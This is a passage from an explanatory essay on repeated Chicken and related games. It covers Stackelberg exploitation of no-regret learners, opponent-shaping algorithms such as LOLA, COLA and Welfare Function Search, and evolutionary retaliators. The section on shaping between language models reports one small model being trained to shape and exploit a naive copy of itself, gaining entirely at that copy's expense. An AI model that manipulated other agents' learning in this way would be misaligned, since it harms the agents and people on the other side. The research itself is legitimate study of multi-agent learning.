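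Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved the general result in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019). They call the no-regret learner's opponent the *optimiser*. In almost any two-player game with a finite number of actions, the optimiser can secure an average payoff as close as it likes to a Stackelberg leader's if the match is long enough. The optimiser does not have to know which no-regret algorithm the learner uses. It can play its fixed Stackelberg strategy in every round, as *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) points out.

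The proof makes the mild assumption that none of the learner's actions is *weakly dominated*, meaning that no other action or mixture of actions does at least as well in every case. This lets the optimiser adjust its strategy slightly so that the reply it wants is strictly the learner's best. Without the assumption, the learner might be indifferent between two replies and keep choosing the one that hurts the optimiser. Chicken meets the condition because swerving and going straight are each the better choice against one of the opponent's actions.

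Stackelberg leaders in this theory may also randomise. If a leader in Chicken goes straight 60% of the time, the learner's best response is still to swerve, and the leader averages 3.3 and the learner 2.1. Always going straight raises the leader's payoff by 0.2 to 3.5 and lowers the learner's by 0.6 to 1.5, so a leader that cares only about its own payoff will always go straight.

### Taking more than a Stackelberg leader

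An optimiser can sometimes do even better by changing its behaviour partway through. Deng and colleagues show this with learners that are *mean-based*, which means that they nearly always choose the action with the best total record so far. Many standard no-regret algorithms work this way. In their example the learner has three actions, and the optimiser's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
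|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, slightly above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

A Stackelberg leader can get only 0 here, but the optimiser can average about 1 per round by playing Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. During the first half, the learner plays Left, which has a small positive record, while the record of Middle falls to −500. After the switch, Left soon has a negative record too. Middle is the best response to Bottom, but it gains only one point per round and needs the whole second half to recover. Right has a record of 0, so the learner plays Right almost to the end and gives the optimiser 2 points per round.

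A learner can protect itself by keeping its *swap regret* low. Swap regret measures how much the learner would have gained by replacing one action with another in exactly those rounds where it used the first. In the example, replacing Right with Middle would have gained a point in almost every round of the second half, so a learner with low swap regret would have switched. Deng and colleagues prove that such a learner never concedes more than the Stackelberg payoff in the long run. They also prove that with only two actions, every no-regret learner has this protection.

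In Chicken, however, this protection doesn't help the learner, because the Stackelberg payoff of 3.5 is the highest in the table and no opponent could get more anyway. A learner with low swap regret is safe from manipulation by the theorists' definition, but against a bully it still swerves throughout the match and gets 1.5.

Later work has found limits to this protection in other games. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) shows that the protection can take effect very slowly. In one example, the leader's extra payoff per round equals the learner's average regret divided by a small number. If that number is 0.01, an average regret of 0.005 gives the leader an extra half point per round. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) considers learners with limited budgets, such as advertisers. They must decide each round whether to spend or save, and no algorithm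 can then guarantee low regret against every opponent, let alone low swap regret.

The optimiser also faces difficulties. A computer can quickly work out the best fixed commitment for any two-player payoff table, but *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) explains that an optimiser planning a whole match must also track the learner's accumulated experience, because each action changes how the learner will respond later. How hard it is to find the most profitable plan depends on what the optimiser knows, which learner it faces and how much it is trying to earn.

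Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024), in *Strategizing against Q-learners*, solved an approximate version of this problem for memoryless Q-learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where Bully gains nothing. Their strategic player knew the learning rule and saw every action, so it could calculate the learner's current estimates and plan how to change them. Two Q-learners cooperated 95% of the time. When the strategic player replaced one of them, cooperation fell to 60%, because the strategic player attacked in some rounds where it had induced the learner to cooperate. With early rounds weighted more heavily, it scored 0.205, compared with 0.104 for the Q-learner it replaced. Littman and Stone had suggested in 2001 that a strategy might exist that would teach the learner to cooperate, exploit it for a few rounds and then start again, but they warned that building one would require detailed knowledge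 of the algorithm. Bully needs much less knowledge of the learner, which makes learners unusually easy to exploit in Chicken.

### People against learning algorithms

People can find these strategies by themselves. In *Rage Against the Machines*, Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008) had more than 600 participants play a market game for 40 rounds against one of five learning programs. Participants knew they were playing a computer but not how it learned. Some played over the internet for a place on a public high-score list, and others played for money in a laboratory.

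Each side chose how much of a product to make, and the price fell as total output rose. The game resembles Chicken because the more one firm makes, the less the other wants to make, and neither profits if both make a lot. If both firms make their best response to each other, each makes 36 units and earns 1,296 points. If one firm instead holds its output at 54, its rival's best response is (108 − 54)/2 = 27 units. The leader then earns 1,458 points and the follower 729.

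One program made the best response to the participant's previous output, with some random variation. Participants quickly learned to exploit it, usually by acting as Stackelberg leaders, though some found more profitable methods. They also exploited a program that searched by trial and error. A reinforcement learning program, which repeated choices that had paid well, allowed the highest profits, but it behaved so randomly that participants needed luck to benefit.

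Only one program resisted, because it copied whichever firm had earned more in the previous round rather than choosing a best response. If a participant made 54 units and earned more than the program, the program made 54 in the next round, and both earned nothing if the participant did the same again. On average, the program earned more than its human opponents. In Chicken, a similar program would copy Bully after a round in which Bully earned 3.5 and it earned 1.5, and the two would crash in every round after that. The program would then earn 1 per round instead of 1.5, but Bully would also earn only 1.

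Participants were much more aggressive than people who played against other people in a similar experiment. The extra aggression increased their profits against programs that gave way. The experiment did not test why they behaved differently, and its market, with over a hundred possible outputs, differs from Chicken. Still, many participants worked out that standing firm would be profitable, even with only 40 rounds and no description of their opponents.

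### How long a learner holds out

Littman and Stone's averages cover only the last 5,000 rounds, so they leave out the points Bully loses while training its opponent. That loss can be estimated from the learner's update rule. A memoryless learner that has grown used to beating an opponent who always swerves will have settled on estimates of 35 for going straight and 34.5 for swerving. If Bully then replaces that opponent, the learner tries swerving after three crashes. But swerving also earns less than it used to, so the learner switches back and forth while both estimates fall. Leaving random actions aside, it crashes about 160 times over some 750 rounds before it swerves for good. During that time Bully averages just under 3 points per round, about the same as it would have earned from mutual swerving. In a much shorter match, Bully would have done better to cooperate with a willing partner,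 while in a much longer one the training period hardly affects its average.

A worse crash trains the learner faster. If a crash pays −100, the first one cuts the learner's estimate for going straight from 35 to 24.65. The learner then swerves for about 70 rounds, until its estimate for swerving falls to the same level. When it tries going straight again, the second crash cuts the estimate for going straight to 14.4. The estimate for swerving will settle at 15, so the learner yields from then on, apart from its random actions.

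However, those random actions can make bullying a losing strategy. A learner that still goes straight by chance in 5% of rounds would reduce Bully's average to 0.95 × 3.5 − 0.05 × 100 = −1.675. Bully would do better by swerving and letting the learner win, for an average of about 1.575. Bully's rule doesn't account for this because it is based on the follower always making its best response. Bullying a learner in a dangerous game therefore works only if the learner has almost stopped experimenting.

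The guarantee also holds only against a single learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which an optimiser faces two no-regret learners and earns less than the Stackelberg payoff. The usual definition of that payoff assumes that the followers reach a Nash equilibrium with each other once the leader has committed, which no-regret learners need not do. The optimiser can still secure a payoff based on a broader notion of equilibrium, in which the followers' actions may be correlated.

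Above all, Bully relies on the learner treating its opponent as fixed. A learner that took into account that its opponent was also learning would have a reason to keep crashing, since the opponent might yield first. Learning slowly also prolongs the crashes. If the learner in the example above had a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, it would take about 1,600 crashes to yield instead of 160. An opponent that could change its strategy might give up long before then, but Bully can't, so the slow learner only loses more against it. Littman and Stone saw that two clever players would each try to put off learning until the last possible moment, which is itself a game of Chicken.

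## Algorithms that learn to bully, and crash against their own copies

Littman and Stone programmed Bully to be stubborn. A program can also learn to be stubborn, provided that it takes into account how its own behaviour changes what its opponent learns. Researchers call this *opponent shaping*. A naive learner ignores this effect, but a shaper may accept a crash now if the crash will teach the opponent to swerve after its next update.

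*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a shaping rule intended to produce cooperation, and tested it on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two naive learners usually ended up attacking each other. Two LOLA learners cooperated by arriving at *tit-for-tat*, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move, although nobody had programmed them to reciprocate. In Chicken, however, the same rule pushes both players towards a crash.

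### What LOLA adds to a naive learner

Suppose driver A goes straight with probability *p* and driver B with probability *q*, independently in each round. Weighting the four standard payoffs by their probabilities gives A an expected payoff of

3 + 0.5*p* − 1.5*q* − *pq*.

A naive learner treats *q* as fixed and moves *p* in whichever direction raises this payoff. The *gradient*, which measures how fast the payoff rises as *p* rises, is

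0.5 − *q*.

A's gradient changes sign at the break-even point of one half, above which A becomes more likely to yield. By the same calculation, B's gradient is 0.5 − *p*.

A LOLA learner assumes that its opponent is a naive learner about to take one such step. It expects B to change *q* by *a*(0.5 − *p*), where *a* is the learning rate that it attributes to B. The rest follows from the payoff formula:

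- If A raises *p* slightly, B's next change in *q* falls by *a* times as much.
- A gains 1.5 + *p* for each unit by which *q* falls.
- Raising *p* therefore brings A an extra benefit of *a*(1.5 + *p*), which comes entirely from B's learning.

LOLA adds this benefit to the naive gradient, so A now follows

0.5 − *q* + *a*(1.5 + *p*).

The added term is positive for every *p* and *q*, so it always pushes LOLA towards going straight. The push is stronger when LOLA models its opponent as a faster learner.

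The same calculation for the auction version of the Prisoner's Dilemma gives an added term of zero. A greedy bidder gains 50 cents whatever the other bidder does, so one bidder's greed doesn't change the direction in which the other learns. A LOLA learner can influence its opponent in this game only through a strategy that reacts to earlier rounds, such as tit-for-tat, whereas in Chicken it can do so by going straight more often.

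### Beating a naive learner, crashing into a copy

Suppose A and B both go straight half the time. Two naive learners would stay there, since both gradients are zero. If A instead uses LOLA with *a* = 0.1, its gradient is 0.2, so it starts going straight more often. This small lead grows until A always goes straight and B always yields. A can win even if B starts out going straight more often. When *p* is one half, a naive learner would give way to a naive opponent that went straight slightly more than half the time, but the LOLA learner gives way only if the opponent goes straight more than 70% of the time.

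When both players use LOLA, each makes the same wrong assumption about the other. At the crash, where *p* and *q* are both 1, each learner's gradient is 2.5*a* − 0.5. If *a* is below 0.2, the gradient is negative and the learners move away from the crash. If *a* is above 0.2, the gradient is positive and neither learner backs down, although each would gain half a point by swerving. At *a* = 0.2, a LOLA learner that always goes straight predicts that its opponent will become 10 percentage points less likely to go straight after one step.

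| Assumed learning rate *a* | Where two LOLA learners settle in Chicken |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | One goes straight and the other yields, unless they start exactly level |
| Between 0.2 and 0.33 | One of the unequal equilibria or the crash, depending on where they start |
| Above 0.33 | The crash, from any starting point |

The exception in the first row applies to identical copies that start from the same point and calculate their gradients exactly, because nothing makes their strategies diverge. At *a* = 0.1, both end up going straight 72% of the time and earn about 1.76 each, compared with 2.25 in the mixed equilibrium.

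When *a* is above one third, a LOLA learner's gradient is positive whatever the opponent does. It would then crash forever into Bully, which never learns. With a crash payoff of −100, the crash becomes a resting point once *a* exceeds about 0.01, because the opponent has a much stronger incentive to swerve and LOLA assumes it will respond to that incentive. Even at that small rate, LOLA predicts that an opponent certain to go straight will become almost certain to swerve in a single step.

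These thresholds apply to learners that adjust their probabilities directly. Published programs often adjust the log-odds instead, which keeps each probability between 0 and 1 but weakens LOLA's added term as the opponent's behaviour approaches certainty. This changes the thresholds, but the added term still pushes the learner towards going straight.

### Predicting the opponent correctly

One obvious fix is to correct LOLA's false assumption. A second-order LOLA learner assumes that its opponent uses ordinary LOLA, a third-order learner assumes a second-order opponent, and so on. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) showed that this sequence does not always converge. Its alternative method, also called COLA, trains neural networks to produce both players' updates together. The training penalises any gap between a player's update and the one a shaper would make if it correctly predicted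 the other player's update.

Willi and colleagues tested several methods in a version of Chicken where both players get 0 if they both swerve and −100 if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets −1 and the other gets 1. The usual form of LOLA, which approximates the effect of the opponent's next step, crashed. So did Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), an earlier correction to LOLA that guarantees convergence to a game's stable points under certain conditions. COLA, the higher-order versions, and a version of LOLA that calculates the opponent's step exactly all swerved when the assumed learning rate was high.

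Correct prediction does not solve the problem in every game, however. Willi and colleagues also studied the Tandem game, in which each player picks a number, gains twice that number, and loses the square of the two numbers' sum. The outcomes are stable when the numbers add up to 1, but they proved that learners who predict each other correctly can still move away from every stable outcome. They call shapers "arrogant" because each tries to steer the other's learning without adapting to being steered, and they concluded that this arrogance can persist when both predict correctly.

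### Shaping between language models

LOLA needs a formula for how the opponent learns, which is hard to obtain when the opponent is a language model. Later methods do without the formula. The shaper instead learns by trial and error how its behaviour affects the opponent over many games. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapts this approach to language models in a method called ShapeLLM.

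Two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, played Chicken against each other. Each player got 2 if both swerved and −5 if they crashed. If only one swerved, that player got 1 and the other got 3. In each round, both copies received a prompt with the payoffs and the previous round's moves, and each replied with a single letter, S for swerve or G for go straight.

The naive copy updated after every game of 20 rounds, to increase its reward per game. The shaper updated only after a trial of five games, to increase its total reward over all five. It could therefore make up for a crash in the first game if the crash made the opponent yield in the other four. Its prompt contained a running count of each outcome in the trial, which let it follow changes in the opponent's behaviour without seeing the opponent's parameters.

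During training, the shaper sharply reduced how often it swerved, and its opponent settled into yielding. After training, the shaper averaged 2.98 per round and its opponent 1.01. When both copies were naive, they averaged 2.00 each, because each of the ten runs settled on one of the unequal equilibria and the wins and losses averaged out. The copies had not learned to swerve together, although mutual swerving would have given them the same average. Shaping therefore determined which player won. Since a one-sided concession gives the pair the same total as mutual swerving, the shaper's gain came entirely at its opponent's expense.

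The result held against opponents that initially behaved differently. Language models are arbitrarily more likely to choose some letters than others, so Garcia Segura and colleagues could change an opponent's initial behaviour by relabelling its two actions. They trained new shapers against opponents that initially swerved about 75%, 50% and 25% of the time, and the shapers earned 3.00, 2.99 and 2.95 respectively. Presenting the payoffs as a table gave 2.99, and lengthening the test games to 100 rounds made little difference. Reversing the order of the actions in the prompt lowered the average to 2.77. Under that prompt, both copies began by swerving almost every time, and in one of the five runs they continued to do so even though the experimenters had added an incentive to explore.

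Garcia Segura and colleagues also tested whether the shaper won only because its prompt contained more information. They gave one of two naive copies a count of the outcomes so far in the current game, and it won in 80% of runs. The information was not enough when they relabelled the opponent's actions so that the opponent started out more aggressive. The better-informed copy then lost every time and earned 1.00, while a shaper trained against that same opponent earned 2.99.

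This test doesn't rule out the shaper's slower learning as an explanation. In the main Chicken experiment, the shaper had a tenth of the naive copy's learning rate and updated less often. With these payoffs, a player does better to swerve if its opponent goes straight more than one time in seven. A copy that started out going straight more often than that, and changed slowly, might therefore outlast a faster learner without any shaping. A match between a slow naive copy and a fast one would help separate the two effects. The experimenters also adjusted the shaper's training settings from one experiment to another but left the naive copy's settings in Chicken unchanged.

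Slow learning would not explain the result in the Prisoner's Dilemma as easily, since Bully gains nothing there. The shaper earned 3.96 per round and its opponent 0.10, whereas mutual attack would have given each 1. During training, the shaper reduced its cooperation, held it for a time at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and then gradually withdrew most of the rest. The same method can help an opponent when the players' interests align. In a game where both did best by choosing the same cooperative action, two naive copies averaged 1.30 each, while a shaper and a naive copy earned about 3.96 each.

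All these results come from one model, far smaller than the ones companies now deploy as agents. Each move was a single letter, so the models could not threaten, promise or explain themselves. Garcia Segura and colleagues also never matched two shapers against each other, the pairing for which the LOLA calculation predicts the most trouble.

### Why two leaders collide

*The Danger Of Arrogance* (Levi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a general reason to expect that trouble. It shows that many shaping methods approximate a Stackelberg leader's strategy and differ mainly in how they estimate the other player's best response. Replacing that best response with a single step of naive learning gives the exact version of LOLA, while simulating many steps gives another published method, the Good Shepherd. Methods that learn by trial and error approach the same strategy when they train against opponents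 that respond well to whatever they do.

A leader chooses its strategy on the assumption that the other player will follow. Levi and colleagues ask what happens when both players choose a leader's strategy, and call a game *non-coincidental* if the resulting pair of strategies is not a Nash equilibrium. A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma is coincidental, because both leaders attack and mutual attack is an equilibrium. A game where both players prefer the same equilibrium is also coincidental, because both leaders head for it. Chicken is non-coincidental, because both leaders go straight, each expecting the other to swerve, and the resulting crash is not an equilibrium.

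The *arrogance penalty* measures the loss from this mistake as the difference between the payoff a leader expects against a follower and the payoff it gets against another leader. With the standard payoffs, a leader expects 3.5 and gets 1, so the penalty is 2.5. Levi and colleagues used the same payoffs as Willi and colleagues, including −100 for a crash, which makes the penalty 101.

Two copies of exact LOLA crashed in Levi and colleagues' experiment, which set the assumed learning rate at 25. Willi and colleagues had found that exact LOLA swerved, but they used a rate of 0.5. So whether two copies of a shaper avoid disaster can depend on settings that their designers chose in advance. Levi and colleagues also leave SOS out of their analysis because they say it deals with arrogance, but it was one of the methods that crashed in Willi and colleagues' test.

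### Learning what to maximise

Levi and colleagues propose changing the shaper's goal. Their shaper still assumes that the opponent will make a selfish best response, but it may maximise something other than its own payoff. They call such a goal a *welfare function* and consider three of them:

- A selfish shaper maximises its own payoff, as a Stackelberg leader does.
- An egalitarian shaper maximises the lower of the two players' payoffs.
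- A fair shaper minimises the difference between the two payoffs.

In Chicken, an egalitarian shaper goes straight half the time. It expects a selfish response, so it expects to get 1.5 if it always swerves and the opponent to get 1.5 if it always goes straight. Going straight half the time makes the lower of the two payoffs as high as possible, because it is just often enough to make swerving as good for the opponent as going straight. Two egalitarian shapers therefore end up at the mixed equilibrium, where each gets 2.25. The fair shaper makes the same choice.

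The size of this improvement over two selfish shapers depends on the payoffs. With a crash payoff of −100, Levi and colleagues calculated that two egalitarian shapers would each swerve about 99% of the time and lose about 0.01 on average, compared with 0 if both always swerved. With the standard payoffs, they would earn three quarters of a point less than if both always swerved.

Comparing two players' payoffs also requires a common unit. Doubling all of one player's payoffs wouldn't change that player's choices, but it might change an egalitarian shaper's choices. Levi and colleagues suggest measuring each player's payoff relative to what it would earn as a successful leader, and dividing by its arrogance penalty. The shaper must then work out both players' leader strategies before it can set its own goal.

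No single welfare function works best in every game or against every opponent, so Levi and colleagues wrote an algorithm, Welfare Function Search, that learns which one to use. It plays many matches in parallel and first picks a function at random for each. An ordinary shaping method, such as exact LOLA, then uses the chosen function as its goal throughout the match. Afterwards, the algorithm resets all the players' strategies and picks a function for each new match. To do this, it draws one past result at random for each function and picks the function with the best result, making a separate set of draws for each match. It compares its own payoffs, so it adopts an egalitarian goal only if doing so serves its own interest.

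In Chicken, it quickly settled on the selfish function against a naive learner and earned as much as exact LOLA. Against its own copy, it switched from the selfish function to a mixture of the other two, and the copies avoided the crash. The table shows why. It gives what a shaper earns under the standard payoffs if it follows its goal exactly.

| The shaper's goal | Against a selfish shaper | Against an egalitarian shaper | Against a naive learner |
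|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 2.25 | 3.5 |
| Egalitarian | 1.25 | 2.25 | About 3.25 |

Against another shaper, a selfish shaper never earns more than an egalitarian one and sometimes earns less. In the Tandem game, a selfish shaper does worse than an egalitarian or fair one whichever of the three goals the opposing shaper has.

The last column shows that against a naive learner, a shaper with a selfish goal earns about a quarter of a point more than one with an egalitarian goal, while the naive learner's payoff falls from about 2.25 to 1.5. The algorithm chooses the selfish goal because it considers only its own payoff. Levi and colleagues present this as a strength, because their method keeps the full performance of a shaper against naive opponents. The method protects the algorithm's copies from one another but does not protect naive learners.

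Welfare Function Search doesn't remove the advantage of commitment either. Suppose one shaper always keeps the selfish goal and the other uses Welfare Function Search. The searching shaper will adopt an egalitarian goal, because that earns it 1.25 instead of 1. The selfish shaper then earns 2.25, no less than it would have earned by being egalitarian too. The searching shaper adapts its goal to the opponent just as a naive learner adapts its action. It would earn 1.5 by simply yielding, but under all three of its goals it acts on the assumption that the opponent will adapt.

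The search also requires trial matches. Levi and colleagues ran 100 matches in parallel, for three episodes of 1,000 learning steps each. If both copies start by choosing among three functions at random, about one early match in nine will pair two selfish shapers. Such pairings are harmless in a simulation, where Levi and colleagues expect the learning to happen, but two programs that first meet on a real road would have no trial matches to help them detect that they are alike.

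### Training against a mixture of opponents

Shapers can also learn to treat copies differently if their training includes other shapers. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on the Prisoner's Dilemma against a mixture of other learning agents and randomly generated fixed strategies. The agents did not know which kind they were facing, so they learned to work it out during a match and adapt. This made them exploitable, and a new agent trained against a frozen copy of one learned to extort unequal cooperation from it. But when two of these extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperating, and both eventually cooperated.

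Weis and colleagues tested only the Prisoner's Dilemma, and mutual extortion may not end as well in Chicken. An extorter in the Prisoner's Dilemma has to cooperate some of the time, because an opponent under constant attack learns to attack back. So when two extorters meet, each already rewards the other for cooperating. A bully in Chicken can get its best payoff by going straight every time, so it gives another bully no reward for swerving.

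*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of what happens when shapers play each other in Chicken. It reports a tournament among seven programs. Each player got 3 if both swerved and 0 if they crashed. If only one swerved, it got 1 and the other got 4. Two entrants, M-FOS and SHAPER, had learned to shape by training only against naive learners. The paper's own entrant, DUOS, uses a neural network to update its strategy after each match, using only its own payoffs and both players' moves. The table gives average payoffs per round for five of the seven programs.

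| Program | Against the naive learner | Against M-FOS | Against SHAPER | Average over all opponents | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | 2.69 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.56 | 1 |
| Naive learner | – | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.53 | 2 |
| DUOS | 3.51 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 1.52 | 3 |
| SHAPER | 3.92 | 0.26 | – | 1.35 | 5 |
| M-FOS | 3.91 | – | 0.06 | 1.34 | 7 |

M-FOS and SHAPER scored almost the maximum against the naive learner but almost nothing against each other, and they had the two lowest scores against their own copies. The naive learner came second overall because it gave way to them and scored nearly 1 point per round, while the shapers that refused to yield were crashing. Reciprocator, which adds to its own reward a term tied to the opponent's payoffs, came first. However, the top three averages are very close, and Reciprocator had the advantage of seeing its opponent's strategy and playing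 2,048 unscored practice matches before each update.

DUOS behaved much like Welfare Function Search. It exploited the naive learner but averaged 2.92 per round against its own copies, close to the 3 for constant mutual swerving. Lee and colleagues had trained it on the Prisoner's Dilemma and entered it in Chicken without further training. At first, matches against copies made up 40% of its training, and the researchers rewarded each copy in them for the average of the two players' payoffs rather than its own payoff. Its cooperation with copies therefore comes partly from a shared goal its designers supplied. That training did not help it against M-FOS and SHAPER, because neither side would yield.

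*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a method that acts on an opponent's beliefs about other players instead of on its strategy directly. Whatever a shaper influences, its success in Chicken still depends on having opponents that will give way. When Lee and colleagues added SHAPER, a second dedicated bully, to the Chicken tournament, M-FOS's average fell from 1.60 to 1.34. The naive learner's average fell only from 1.64 to 1.53, and it moved from fourth place to second.

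## What stops bullies: other bullies and retaliators

A bully needs someone to exploit, so each new bully makes bullying less profitable for the rest. Suppose that many people each enter a program in a series of long matches with the standard payoffs, and that each must choose between a bully and a responsive agent. Two responsive agents fall at random into one of the unequal equilibria, so they average 2.5, halfway between 1.5 and 3.5. Leaving out the early rounds, in which responsive agents are still learning, the programs earn these averages per round:

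| | Against a bully | Against a responsive agent |
|---|---|---|
| **A bully earns** | 1 | 3.5 |
| **A responsive agent earns** | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The payoffs come in the same order as in Chicken, so choosing a strategy is itself a game of Chicken. If nearly everyone else enters a responsive agent, a bully earns more. If nearly everyone else enters a bully, a responsive agent earns more. When a share *b* of the programs are bullies,

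- a bully averages *b* + 3.5(1 − *b*) = 3.5 − 2.5*b*, and
- a responsive agent averages 1.5*b* + 2.5(1 − *b*) = 2.5 − *b*.

Bullies and responsive agents earn the same, about 1.83, when the share of bullies, *b*, is two thirds. If the share is lower, bullies earn more, so more people enter them, and if it is higher, people switch to responsive agents. At two thirds, four matches in nine pair two bullies, which crash every time, and every program earns two thirds of a point less than if nobody had entered a bully.

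Fewer bullies can persist when a crash is worse. With a crash payoff of −100, the balance point falls to about 1% and the average payoff is 2.49, almost what responsive agents earn on their own.

This limits the number of bullies but does not stop a particular bully from winning. If only two designers face each other and one visibly commits to entering a bully, the other does best to enter a responsive agent.

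### Hawks, Mice and Retaliators

Evolution can produce the same balance without anyone choosing a strategy, if animals that do better leave more offspring that behave as they do. Maynard Smith and Price wanted to explain why animals of the same species seldom fight to the death. They simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies. The winner gained 60 points, a seriously injured animal lost 100, and each dangerous move had a 10% chance of causing a serious injury. Scratches brought small penalties, and finishing quickly earned a bonus.

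Besides Hawk and Retaliator, the simulation included "Mouse", which never uses dangerous tactics and flees as soon as its opponent uses them. The table shows what each row's strategy earned on average against each column's.

| | Against Mouse | Against Hawk | Against Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mouse** | 29.0 | 19.5 | 29.0 |
| **Hawk** | 80.0 | −19.5 | −18.1 |
| **Retaliator** | 29.0 | −22.3 | 29.0 |

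Hawk and Mouse alone form a game of Chicken, and by the calculation above they would balance at about 57% Hawks. In a population made up almost entirely of Retaliators, however, a Hawk averages −18.1 and a Retaliator 29, so Hawks die out.

Maynard Smith and Price called Retaliator an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, meaning roughly that once most of a population uses it, no mutant strategy does better. But a Mouse among Retaliators does equally well, because neither starts a dangerous fight. The paper adds a stricter condition for such ties, that the established strategy must do better against the newcomer than the newcomer does against itself. Retaliator fails this test because both strategies earn 29 against a Mouse. Mice can therefore become more common by chance.

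The spread of Mice makes aggression profitable again. The simulation also included "Prober-Retaliator", which occasionally tries a dangerous move. It backs off if the opponent hits back and otherwise presses on. Once Mice make up more than 7% of the population, Prober-Retaliator replaces Retaliator as the main type. Maynard Smith and Price point out that a real population always contains some animals that behave like Mice because they are young, old or ill.

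The advantage of retaliation also depends on surviving the first blow. When the chance of serious injury from a dangerous move rises from 10% to 90%, Hawk becomes the stable strategy, because an animal that strikes first usually wins before its opponent can strike back.

Since the best reply to a Hawk is to retreat, an animal gains by recognising reckless opponents and avoiding them. Others can then gain by pretending to be in an uncontrollable rage. If most apparent rages are faked, it pays to call the bluff, so a truly reckless animal needs a signal that others cannot fake. Maynard Smith and Price suggest that musth is such a signal in male elephants. It is a periodic state of aggression in which a dark fluid runs down the face. Other elephants avoid a male in musth, and he may keep a higher rank for some time afterwards.

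### How Godfather deters an opponent

Godfather, the other leader Littman and Stone built, retaliates within a repeated match. It first looks for a *targetable pair*, a pair of actions that gives each player more than its security level. In Chicken, only mutual swerving qualifies, because yielding to an aggressor earns no more than the security level.

In Chicken, Godfather plays tit-for-tat. It swerves in the first round and after every round in which its opponent swerves. If the opponent goes straight, Godfather goes straight in the next round, regardless of its own payoff, to hold the opponent to its security level of 1.5.

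Whether the threat works depends on how much the opponent cares about the next round. Let *δ* be the opponent's discount factor, so that a point in the next round is worth *δ* points now. Over two rounds, the opponent can expect

- 3 + 3*δ* from swerving both times, and
- 3.5 + 1.5*δ* from going straight once and then swerving while Godfather punishes it.

After that, both drivers go back to swerving, so later rounds make no difference. Going straight gains half a point now and loses a point and a half in the next round, so it brings no net gain if *δ* is at least one third. The discount factor can also stand for the chance that the match continues, in which case a one-in-three chance of another round is enough to keep a selfish opponent swerving. Going straight forever brings a net gain only if *δ* is below 0.2.

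The one-third threshold does not depend on how bad the crash is, because an opponent who accepts the punishment never crashes. Game theorists have proved results of this kind, known as *folk theorems*, in which the threat of punishment makes a mutually beneficial outcome an equilibrium of the repeated game.

The threat fails against a bully. After the first round, Godfather crashes every time, which reduces the bully's payoff from 3.5 to 1 per round but leaves Godfather with 1 when it could earn 1.5 by yielding. If the bully never changes, Godfather gains nothing by crashing, although other players may benefit if bullying becomes less common.

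### A population with all three types

The next table adds retaliators to the population. Its figures are illustrative, based on idealised long-run averages, and assume that responsive agents can learn that a retaliator rewards swerving.

| | Against a bully | Against a responsive agent | Against a retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A bully earns** | 1 | 3.5 | 1 |
| **A responsive agent earns** | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
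| **A retaliator earns** | 1 | 3 | 3 |

In a population of retaliators, a newly arrived bully earns 1 while everyone else earns 3. A newly arrived responsive agent also earns 3, so a few can enter and spread by chance. As they spread, bullies have more agents to exploit. Once responsive agents exceed two thirds of the population, the first bully to arrive would earn more than they do. Once they exceed four fifths, it would also earn more than retaliators.

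Retaliators have an advantage over responsive agents, because a retaliator and a responsive agent always both swerve, while two responsive agents fall into unequal roles. But retaliators lose half a point in each round against a bully. The two effects are the same size, so retaliators earn more than responsive agents only while responsive agents outnumber bullies.

If responsive agents cooperated more with each other, retaliators would find it harder to compete. Littman and Stone's learners with memory averaged a payoff of about 2.87 when they played each other. At that level, responsive agents would have to outnumber bullies by almost four to one before retaliators earned more. If responsive agents always swerved with each other, they would do better than retaliators whenever there were any bullies, because they would be protected from bullies without having to retaliate themselves.

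A population can therefore end up in two different states. If retaliators are established first, they earn 3 each. But if two thirds of the population are already bullies and the rest are responsive, everyone earns 1.83. A newly arrived retaliator earns only 1.67, so it is harder for retaliators to drive bullies out than to keep them out.

### Objections to retaliation

In a repeated match, a retaliator has two reasons to carry out the punishment, even though yielding earns more than crashing in that round. If the opponent accepts the punishment and swerves, the retaliator earns 3.5 in that round, more than from mutual swerving. If the opponent resists, the retaliator earns half a point less from each crash than from yielding, but each later round of mutual swerving earns it 1.5 points more than yielding, so one such round makes up for three crashes.

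The retaliator also has more to lose. Giving in permanently would leave it 1.5 points per round worse off than mutual swerving, whereas an aggressor who gives in loses only 0.5. If both are equally patient and each would rather concede than crash for ever, the retaliator has reason to hold out longer. However, a crash payoff of −100 raises the loss from each crash to 101.5 points, which takes 68 rounds of mutual swerving to recover. This makes a threat to retaliate much less believable on a road than in a mild bargaining dispute.

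Mistakes are a more serious problem. Suppose two copies of Godfather are swerving together and one goes straight by accident. In the next round the other goes straight in reply, while the first copies the other's swerve. They then take turns going straight and average 2.5 instead of 3. Another mistake may return them to swerving together, or it may leave both going straight. If mistakes are rare and equally likely for each copy and each action, the pair will eventually spend a quarter of the time swerving together, half taking turns and a quarter crashing. Their average is then 2.25, the same as if they chose by tossing coins, no matter how rare the mistakes are.

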